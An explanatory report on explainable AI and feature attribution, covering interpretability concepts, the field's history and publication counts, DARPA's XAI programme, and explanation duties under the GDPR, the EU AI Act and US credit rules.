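# Explainable AI and feature attribution: why the field has grown since 2019, and what counts as part of it

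## What explainable AI tries to explain

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that help people understand why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. These models score loan applications, label X-ray images, write text and estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Some researchers build tools that explain finished models. Others design models simple enough to understand without such tools, or test whether explanations are correct and whether they help anyone. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, limit it to methods that explain a model after training, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, include every effort to uncover how an AI system reasons and behaves. This report uses the broader definition.

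### Why nobody can read a network like a program

A trained model is a function. It takes an input, such as the figures on a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability or a label. The function has parameters, and training sets them: an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs on a large set of examples come close to the correct answers. In a linear model each input feature has one parameter, its weight, and the output is a weighted sum:

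f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Anyone can read this model directly. If the weight on debt is −0.2 per thousand dollars, another thousand dollars of debt lowers any applicant's score by 0.2.

A deep neural network consists of the same kind of weighted sums, stacked in layers, with a simple nonlinear step after each sum. Because of the nonlinear step, a weight alone no longer shows how an input affects the output. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − 3b). With a = 3 and b = 1, the output is 3, and a slightly larger b lowers it. With a = 1 and b = 2, the sum is −4, the output is 0, and a slightly larger b changes nothing. The effect of the weight −3 therefore depends on the rest of the input. A large language model has billions of such weights, and each layer's output is the next layer's input.

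Size is only part of what makes a neural network hard to understand. Large software projects also run to millions of lines, but programmers choose and name the variables and divide the work into functions, which nobody does for a network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite the researcher Chris Olah, who compares understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which is in machine code without the programmer's names and comments. A network may be even harder to understand than that, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and so doesn't represent one quantity that could be named.

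A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose computation they cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that their owners keep secret. Her example of a secret one is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, with more than 130 factors, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could follow it if the company published it. Most XAI research deals with functions that people cannot follow even after they are published.

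### Four distinctions

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. An interpretable model needs no such procedure, because its own decision rule is short enough to follow. Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A defendant could check the result by hand. The model comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that such lists reached a mean accuracy of 0.665 on held-out data, against 0.660 for COMPAS. The standard deviation across the ten test sets was almost 0.02 for each, so the two are about equally accurate, and neither is very accurate. Rudin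 claims that simple models usually match complex ones on data like these, a table with a few meaningful columns, but she is more cautious about images.

The second distinction is between local explanations, which cover one prediction, and global explanations, which cover the model's behaviour as a whole. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guistrin, 2016), which introduced the method LIME, describes a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. This explanation is local, whereas a global one might rank symptoms over all patients. The two can differ without either being wrong, because recent travel might decide a handful of cases but barely affect an average over thousands.

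Methods also differ in how much access they need and which models they work on. Suppose someone wants to know which part of a photograph led a classifier to the label "dog". She can cover one patch at a time and note when the score for "dog" drops, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did. This method is model-agnostic because it needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any image classifier. She can instead use the network's weights to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score. This is much faster, but it is model-specific because it requires access to the internals and a model of the right type. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) adds a practical objection to model-specific methods. Practitioners commonly try many types of model and keep whichever predicts best, so they cannot know in advance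 which explanation tool they will need.

The last distinction, between plausibility and faithfulness, causes the most trouble. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. They describe a tool that claims to mark the important words in a text, but marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the marked words looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. The opinion of human judges is not evidence either, because people who could recognise the model's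 real reasoning would not need the explanation.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin notes that most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, and that both factors correlate with race in the data she knows. A second model built on race could therefore reproduce many of the first model's predictions, but it would be wrong to tell a defendant that the first model's prediction was based on his being black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She argues only that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history, and outsiders cannot easily check this because the formula is secret.

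Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that every explanation is an approximation and loses information, but they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. They add that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

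### The main kinds of explanation

A refused loan can be explained in several ways. Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the model's output, measured against a baseline such as the average applicant. For example, debt might have lowered the output by 0.30 and a steady salary raised it by 0.10. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate the bank's model, either for all applicants or only for those similar to this one. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision, which in Rudin's example is $1,000 less debt. Training-data attribution identifies the past loans in the training data that most influenced the refusal. A concept-based explanation refers to a concept people understand, such as irregular income, that researchers have found in the model's internal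 representations. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a particular task, such as weighing debts against earnings. Written reasoning is the text a language model produces about its decision, either before the answer (a chain of thought) or afterwards as a justification.

These kinds overlap. LIME, for example, fits a surrogate model around a single input and takes feature scores from it. Written reasoning differs from the others because it is already fluent prose and so tends to sound plausible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats as a separate question whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision process. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) concludes that researchers have to intervene and see what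 changes, because the steps can't be shown to match that process just by reading them and finding them sensible.

### From expert systems to SHAP

Programs that could explain their output existed before the models that explainable AI now studies. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, names MYCIN as probably the first explainability method. MYCIN was a medical program of the 1970s that used if-then rules from human experts to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Users could type questions in English, and the program could print the rules behind its advice. XPLAIN, a later system for drug therapy, worked similarly. A doctor who wondered why it had requested a calcium reading could enter "Why?", and the program would print its current goal and the step it had reached.

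*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes why this disappointed. One MYCIN rule stated that an infection in a patient from California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. The program could display the rule, but it contained nothing about why living there should matter. By the late 1980s researchers used the term "recap as explanation myth" for the mistake of assuming that a true account of a program's steps is necessarily what the user wanted to know. Explanations were in demand, and in a ranking of 15 abilities desired in medical systems, explaining decisions to physicians came first, while never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. The same problem arose in teaching. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) recounts that in 1983 the computer scientist William Clancey questioned whether loose sets of if-then rules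 were suitable for instruction at all.

One response was to separate explanation from problem-solving. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes REX, a system of the early 1990s in which one component reached the answer and another reconstructed an argument for it that users would find easier to understand. This was already a post hoc explanation, and the argument users read might not have been the one that produced the answer.

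Expert systems then fell out of favour, and so did work on explaining them. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". The phrase fits research on expert systems better than it fits statistics. Molnar and colleagues trace interpretable modelling back to the regression methods of the early nineteenth century, and their milestones include the built-in measure of feature importance in random forests, a popular prediction method from 2001.

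Deep learning produced accurate models whose workings were poorly understood. In 2012 a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, achieved an error rate of 16.4 percent on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark, compared with 26.1 percent for the next-best entry. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* reports the result and remarks that there was "little insight" into how such networks achieve it. Within weeks of that paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, presented saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most alter the score for a given label. They credit a similar technique to Baehrens and colleagues in 2010. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in photographs, although their network had been trained only on labels, not positions. The error was 46.4 percent,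 compared with 29.9 percent for the winner of that year's competition, which did train on positions. The maps therefore contain information about where an object is, but they reveal much less about what the network does with that information. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

LIME followed in 2016, with an experiment that became a standard illustration. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to label snowy pictures "wolf". The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the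 change may have come from the students looking at the pictures a second time, and the flaw was easy to spot. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides an output among the input features by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The paper also showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same mathematical form.

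Between 2018 and 2020, surveys and position papers turned these scattered methods into a field with a shared literature. Adadi and Berrada's survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* and Rudin's argument against post hoc explanation both appeared in 2018. Mueller and colleagues wrote their history for a research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions and a short history by Molnar and colleagues followed in 2020. The field's name became standard in the same years, though not everyone liked it. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) avoids the abbreviation "XAI" because readers associated it with the DARPA programme. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of models that are simple by design, objects that recent papers had mistakenly treated an older field as part of a new one.

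The date when the field took off depends on the label used to track it. Molnar and colleagues put it around 2015, based on Google searches and on papers with the terms "interpretable machine learning" or "explainable AI". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two works from 2017, 22 from 2018 and rapid growth afterwards. Rudin notes that many papers on interpretable models have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title. A title search for those words would miss them. The reasons for the field's growth are therefore hard to separate from the question of who decides what belongs to it.

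## How much the literature has grown, and how the papers are counted

Estimates of the field's size range from a few hundred papers to more than 18,000, depending on where researchers searched and which terms they used. All of them show rapid growth, but they differ on when it began.

### Counts of a single phrase

The simplest method is to count the papers that contain a fixed phrase. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka did this in Web of Science, an index of journals and conference proceedings. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" returned one paper each for 2004, 2005 and 2006, and only 22 for 2018. On 8 May 2025 it returned 934 papers for 2022, 1,274 for 2023 and 1,963 for 2024. The yearly total grew by 36 percent in 2023 and by 54 percent in 2024.

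Searches for similar phrases return very different totals. "Interpretable machine learning" went from 4 papers in 2014 to 960 in 2024, but "interpretable artificial intelligence", which means almost the same, returned only 64 papers for 2024. Searching for the second phrase alone would make the field of interpretable models look much smaller than it is. Authors also came to prefer "explainable" to "interpretable". In 2018 the two "interpretable" phrases together had 33 papers, more than "explainable artificial intelligence", but by 2024 they had only about half as many as that phrase. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) finds the same reversal in Scopus, another large index. There, 7,767 publications combine "machine learning" with "interpretability", but since 2022 papers on explainable machine learning have outnumbered those on interpretable machine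 learning.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two problems with literature searches. "Exclusion" means that a search misses relevant papers because they use different words, and "broadness" means that it returns papers on other subjects that use the same words. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka met both problems when they searched for papers on mechanistic interpretability. Most of the results in PubMed, a medical database, concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as models of brain tumours. When they added "neural networks" to the query, they lost papers they wanted. Narrowing a query usually reduces broadness but increases exclusion, and widening it does the opposite.

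### How Jacovi built a collection of 5,199 papers

In *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) tried to limit both errors by combining keywords with citations and his own judgement. In December 2022 he searched Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, for 20 terms, including "xai", "explainability", "interpretable model", "feature attribution" and "saliency". A paper had to contain at least two of them in its title and abstract, because he couldn't reliably filter papers with only one match ("xai", for example, is also a name). This search produced 3,101 papers. He checked a random sample of 100, and 99 belonged to the field.

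The sample can show whether the search was too broad, but not how many XAI papers it missed. Jacovi next added 766 papers that the search had missed, taken from lists other researchers had compiled, which brought the total to 3,867. He then checked the 2,000 works that these papers cited most and found another 648 on XAI, for a total of 4,515. Citations can lead to work from before the vocabulary settled. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, for instance, has none of the 20 search terms in its title, but it is among the computer-science papers that XAI papers cite most.

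In the fourth step, Jacovi followed citations to and from every paper in the set, kept the papers that contained two of his terms, and repeated this until he found no new ones. This added 709 papers, for a total of 5,224. The original search had missed all 709, although they met its criterion. Finally, he removed 25 papers that did not belong, which left 5,199. About 40 percent of the collection came from outside the first keyword search.

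Most of the papers come from computer science, so the overall growth curve follows that field's. Outside computer science, Jacovi finds the largest spikes in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and he describes the growth in medicine as exponential. These are relative increases, so a modest number of new papers can produce a spike in a field that has few. Medical XAI papers cite computer-science papers far more often than the reverse, which suggests that medicine mostly adopted methods from elsewhere. Computer-science papers cite psychology papers more often than psychology papers cite them.

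Jacovi warns that his method favours computer science, influential papers and authors who use the field's usual terms. It likely misses papers in medicine or law, so the true number outside computer science is probably higher than his count. He also advises treating 2022 as a partial year, because some conferences had not yet released their proceedings.

### Why the starting year moves

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, covered a narrower set of papers, those from 2014 to 2020 at twelve leading computer-science conferences. They searched titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Such a search can find the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, whose titles contain "Explaining" and "Interpreting" respectively, but not "explainable AI". The search returned 606 papers, or 494 after they removed workshop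 papers, tutorials and similar items. Of these, they kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model.

Nauta and colleagues' set has five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, then a steady rise from 2016 with a marked jump in 2018. They did not find the exponential growth that Adadi and Berrada reported in their 2018 survey, except at two of the twelve conferences, ACL and ICML. Exponential growth means an increase of roughly the same percentage each year, which is hard to tell apart from a steady climb with only 361 papers over seven years. Nauta and colleagues also left out journals and medical venues, so their result does not contradict what Jacovi found in medicine.

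Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026) give the latest start date for the field's growth in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of records from many sources, for terms including "explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" and "explainability". They kept 1,521 of 3,000 records after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. They found very few papers before 2018, a slow rise from 2019, a steep one after 2020 and a peak in 2023 and 2024. They attribute a fall in 2025 to records that OpenAlex had not yet indexed, so it isn't evidence of a decline.

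Shrinivasa and colleagues' 3,000 records can't be the whole literature. They searched for more terms over a longer period than Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who found 4,171 papers from 2022 to 2024 with a single phrase. The papers Shrinivasa and colleagues kept average 123 citations each, which is very high for a field in which most papers are recent. Their search probably favoured well-known work, so the curve may reflect prominent papers more than the field's total output. They also restricted the search to articles and reviews in English.

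Other studies have collected more papers. Shrinivasa and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who analysed 4,781 publications from Scopus. They also cite Celepkolu and colleagues (2025), who analysed 13,961 records from Web of Science and found that output grew by about 62 percent from 2023 to 2024. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to identify 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability.

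| Source | What the researchers searched | What they counted | When the growth appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science | "explainable artificial intelligence" | from 2018 |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science | either "interpretable" phrase | slow until 2018, then faster |
| Nauta and colleagues | twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | title words, then a manual check | from 2016, with a jump in 2018 |
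| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar, curated lists and citations, to the end of 2022 | two of 20 terms, or manual selection | outside computer science, spikes in 2016, 2018 and 2021 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex, 2016–2025 | any of several terms, after cleaning | from 2019, steeper after 2020 |

Growth was already visible in 2018 in several of these counts, and in 2016 at the conferences, so a 2019 start is a little late. Most of the papers, however, appeared after 2019.

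### Did XAI grow faster than AI research?

Part of the growth in explainable AI papers might simply reflect the expansion of AI research as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts English-language AI publications in computer science, using OpenAlex and an automatic classifier. The total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure was 6.3 percent higher than the year before, which puts 2023 at about 243,000.

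Dividing Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's counts for "explainable artificial intelligence" by these totals gives 0.53 percent for 2023 and 0.76 percent for 2024. If AI output in 2018 was at least as high as in 2013, the 22 papers from 2018 made up no more than 0.02 percent of it. The ratio therefore rose at least 35-fold from 2018 to 2024.

The percentages are not true shares, because the two counts come from different databases and Web of Science includes XAI papers from medicine and other fields that the Stanford total leaves out. The trend is more reliable than the level, but authors may have relabelled work they would have done anyway. A switch from "interpretable" to "explainable" can't account for the rise, because the two phrases together had at most 55 papers in 2018, and "explainable artificial intelligence" alone had 1,963 in 2024, about 36 times as many. AI research grew only two and a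 half times between 2013 and 2024. It is harder to rule out that authors relabelled work that had used neither phrase, such as research on saliency maps.

Counts of conference papers allow a second comparison that depends less on one phrase. Nauta and colleagues found five XAI papers from 2014 at their twelve conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers that year at only four of the twelve, so XAI's share was below half a percent. For 2025, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) identifies 108 related papers among the 1,978 accepted at ACL, a language processing conference (5.5 percent), and 79 among the 2,871 at CVPR, a computer vision conference (2.8 percent). Some of the increase comes from the change of method, because Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts and Nauta and colleagues searched only titles, but this is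 unlikely to explain all of the tenfold difference between the 2014 share and ACL's share in 2025.

XAI papers have also become more numerous because AI conferences have grown. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports that five leading AI conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. The number of XAI papers at such conferences would have risen considerably even if their share had stayed the same. XAI outgrew AI research as a whole, but it was not the only field to do so. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counts 1,278 papers on responsible AI, a broad category that includes work on bias and fairness, at leading conferences in 2024. That was 28.8 percent more than in 2023, after yearly increases since 2019.

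### What the papers are about

Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined what recent papers do. They began with papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers presented mainly as studies of the explainability of machine-learning models. This left 617 papers, and they used the model to answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each. They give the period as 2023–2024, but their results by conference include ICLR 2025 and not ICLR 2023.

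The questions are about what a paper claims, such as whether it claims to test faithfulness, not how good the test was. To check the model's answers, the researchers picked 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88 percent), but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 percent. They also checked only about one answer per question, which is too few to tell which questions the model handled badly.

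Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31 percent of the papers, followed by mechanistic interpretability at 19 percent and feature attribution, including saliency maps, at 18 percent. A paper could count under several topics. The share on mechanistic interpretability rose from 8 percent at ICML 2023 to 30 percent at ICLR 2025. Feature attribution remains much more prominent in practice than in this research, since 71 percent of the practitioners and researchers whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had used it. Computer vision was the most common application area, at 46 percent of the papers, compared with 26 percent for language.

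Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "XAI" for post hoc methods and treat interpretable models separately. But the language model classified half of their 617 papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post hoc explanations of black boxes. If those classifications are right, applying their definition strictly would remove about half of the sample.

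A new method was the main contribution of 77 percent of the papers, while 11 percent contained a formal definition of what explainability or interpretability requires. About 20 percent emphasised theory, but on closer inspection the theory usually dealt with side issues. Faithfulness tests appeared in 56 percent of the papers and user studies in only 11 percent. The model's errors matter little for the 77 percent figure. The two figures of 11 percent are less secure, because a model that wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in nine would produce them even if no paper contained a definition or a user study.

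Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has developed methods before settling what the methods should achieve, and that results therefore don't build on one another. To the objection that deep learning also developed methods before theory, they reply that deep learning researchers could clearly measure progress by the accuracy of predictions on shared tests, and that XAI has no such measure. On this view, growth in the number of papers is poor evidence that researchers understand models better.

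The share of papers with user studies depends on how researchers select and read the papers. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced a method and found user studies in 22 percent. Moshkovitz and colleagues found half that share at the machine-learning conferences, but almost 20 percent at ACL and CVPR. Suh and colleagues searched 18,254 papers for terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, found them in 253, and confirmed a human study in 128, or 0.7 percent of the total. Their search would miss studies described in other words, so 0.7 percent is best read as a minimum.

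## How funders and the law created demand for explanations

Authors who explain the growth of XAI often point to two events in 2016. DARPA announced a research programme on explanation, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over decisions that computers make about them. Afroogh and colleagues write that DARPA turned an older idea into a formal research enterprise and that the GDPR made XAI a matter of legal compliance. Both events created demand for explanations, although DARPA and European legislators wanted different kinds. Whether either event made the literature grow is harder to show.

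### What DARPA paid for

DARPA began planning its Explainable AI programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. Gunning's slides for a briefing on 11 August 2016, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed questions that users of opaque systems needed to answer: why the system did one thing and not another, when it would fail, and how to correct an error. The intended users were people who depend on a system in their work, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a program's alerts to pursue, or an operator who must decide which missions to give a drone.

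*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. A list of SHAP scores covers only the rationale for one output and does not show a user where the model tends to fail.

The programme supported three approaches. "Deep explanation" meant changing a neural network so that it learned more understandable features or produced explanations itself. "Interpretable models" meant techniques that learn more structured or causal models. "Model induction" meant experimenting with a finished black box to infer an approximate model of it, and Gunning and Aha give LIME as their example. A graph in Gunning's slides showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the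 least accurate and most explainable. He labelled it "notional", so it illustrates an assumption rather than measurements. Rudin reprinted the graph in 2018 as a fictional depiction of a trade-off that she thinks often does not exist.

Gunning expected 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose 11, plus one team for the psychology of explanation. If all 11 received amounts in that range for four years, development cost between $35 million and $88 million. Charles River Analytics, which led a team working on causal explanations, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, near the top of the range. The psychology work was cheaper. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reports $808,450 over four years for Mueller, whose written history of explanation in expert systems came out of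 this project.

### Success as users' understanding and trust

DARPA judged explanations by their effect on people. Gunning and Aha write that only experiments with users can show whether an explanation works, though an automatic measure would be convenient. The experiments covered satisfaction, task performance, trust and the user's mental model (how well the user understood the system and could predict what it would do). The evaluation plan gave "extra credit" for finding and correcting the system's errors. The aim was "appropriate" trust, so it would count as a failure if a user came to trust a bad system more.

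The evaluation plan had four conditions. People would use the new system without explanations, with partial explanations, or with full explanations, and a control group would use the best available system that had no explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing it with the control group's system shows whether making a system explainable has reduced its accuracy.

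These tests measure how useful an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model. The word-marking tool that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would score very well on task performance and appropriate trust, although its explanations are false. Asking users to predict what the model will do with a new input is a better check, because the marked words would not help them answer.

By 2021 the programme had run studies with 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's talk on the results, Turek reports that users prefer systems that give explanations. The explanations improved users' work only when the task was difficult enough for help to matter. They helped more when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. Letting users give the system advice, such as written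 rules for a self-driving car, raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. Turek doesn't report how large these effects were.

The choice of measure matters because a radiologist who can predict a model's answer may still make the wrong diagnosis. In one project, radiologists saw a classifier's decision about a collapsed lung together with examples of what it had learned. Turek reports that they could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition, so the examples evidently conveyed something about the model. Another project used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points on three datasets. This benefit did not require any user to understand the classifier.

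*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's more critical review of its part in the programme, concludes that explanations must be tailored closely to their setting, and that many apparently capable agents trained by trial and error are too brittle to explain.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented, but even then the organisation must usually let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such decision-making when obtaining their data, and Article 15 lets people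 ask about it later. All three require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explicit right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least describe how input features relate to predictions, including which features matter most. Feature attribution provides something close to this.

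Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right exists, because recitals are not binding and legislators had removed the right to an explanation from the binding text during negotiations. They also distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. Article 13 requires an organisation to provide the information before it has made any decision, so that information can only be general. Article 15 has the same wording, so they inferred that it requires no more. They added that the word "solely" excludes many decisions in which a person has some part.

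Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that the law's binding text was enough. They argued that information about a system's logic is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, and that someone contesting a refusal needs to know the reason for it. They also doubted that explaining a model's logic could be kept separate from explaining a particular decision, since a person who knows the logic and her own data can often work out the decision.

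The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The Court held that Article 15 gives people in her position a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

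The Court had already narrowed the objection about "solely" in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final refusal to the lender.

A bare list of SHAP scores would probably fail the Court's test. It could show which data mattered, but most applicants would not know what a score of −0.30 means or which average it refers to. The Court also suggested that a company might tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. SHAP scores don't show this. Suppose one lender refuses applicants only if they have both high debt and a new job, while another refuses anyone with either. If an applicant has both and is compared with a baseline applicant who has neither, SHAP assigns half of the refusal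 to each factor at both lenders. This is because SHAP averages over the two orders in which the factors can be added, and each factor triggers the refusal in one of them. But if the applicant paid off her debt, the first lender would accept her and the second would still refuse. A counterfactual explanation would tell her this.

### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in credit scoring, recruitment and education. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output. Providers must also supply instructions that include any information deployers need to do this. The article doesn't prescribe a method. The reader may be a trained bank employee, so a screen of SHAP scores could help a provider comply if the instructions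 explain the baseline and the scores' limits.

Article 86 lets a person who believes a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but the system need not have made it alone, so the right also covers decisions in which an official or bank clerk took part. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. SHAP scores alone would not satisfy Article 86, because they describe the model's output and the person is also entitled to know how the deployer used that output, such as whether a clerk could overrule it.

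Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 13 therefore does not yet bind the provider of a credit model. The position of Article 86 is less clear, because the European Commission's original proposal for the amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86. Without those rules, it is uncertain which systems the article covers.

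### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender can name a factor, such as "length of employment", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

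This is the legal duty closest to feature attribution. The commentary even describes two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. On a scorecard that adds up points, the SHAP score measured against all applicants is the same difference:

φᵢ = sᵢ − s̄ᵢ

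Here sᵢ is the applicant's points for factor i, and s̄ᵢ is the average for the comparison group. Suppose she gets 15 points for debt and 50 for payment history. The averages for all applicants are 40 and 60, so her differences are −25 and −10, and debt is the main reason. The averages for applicants who just passed are 20 and 62, so compared with them her differences are −5 and −12, and payment history is the main reason. The commentary allows both methods, although they give her different main reasons.

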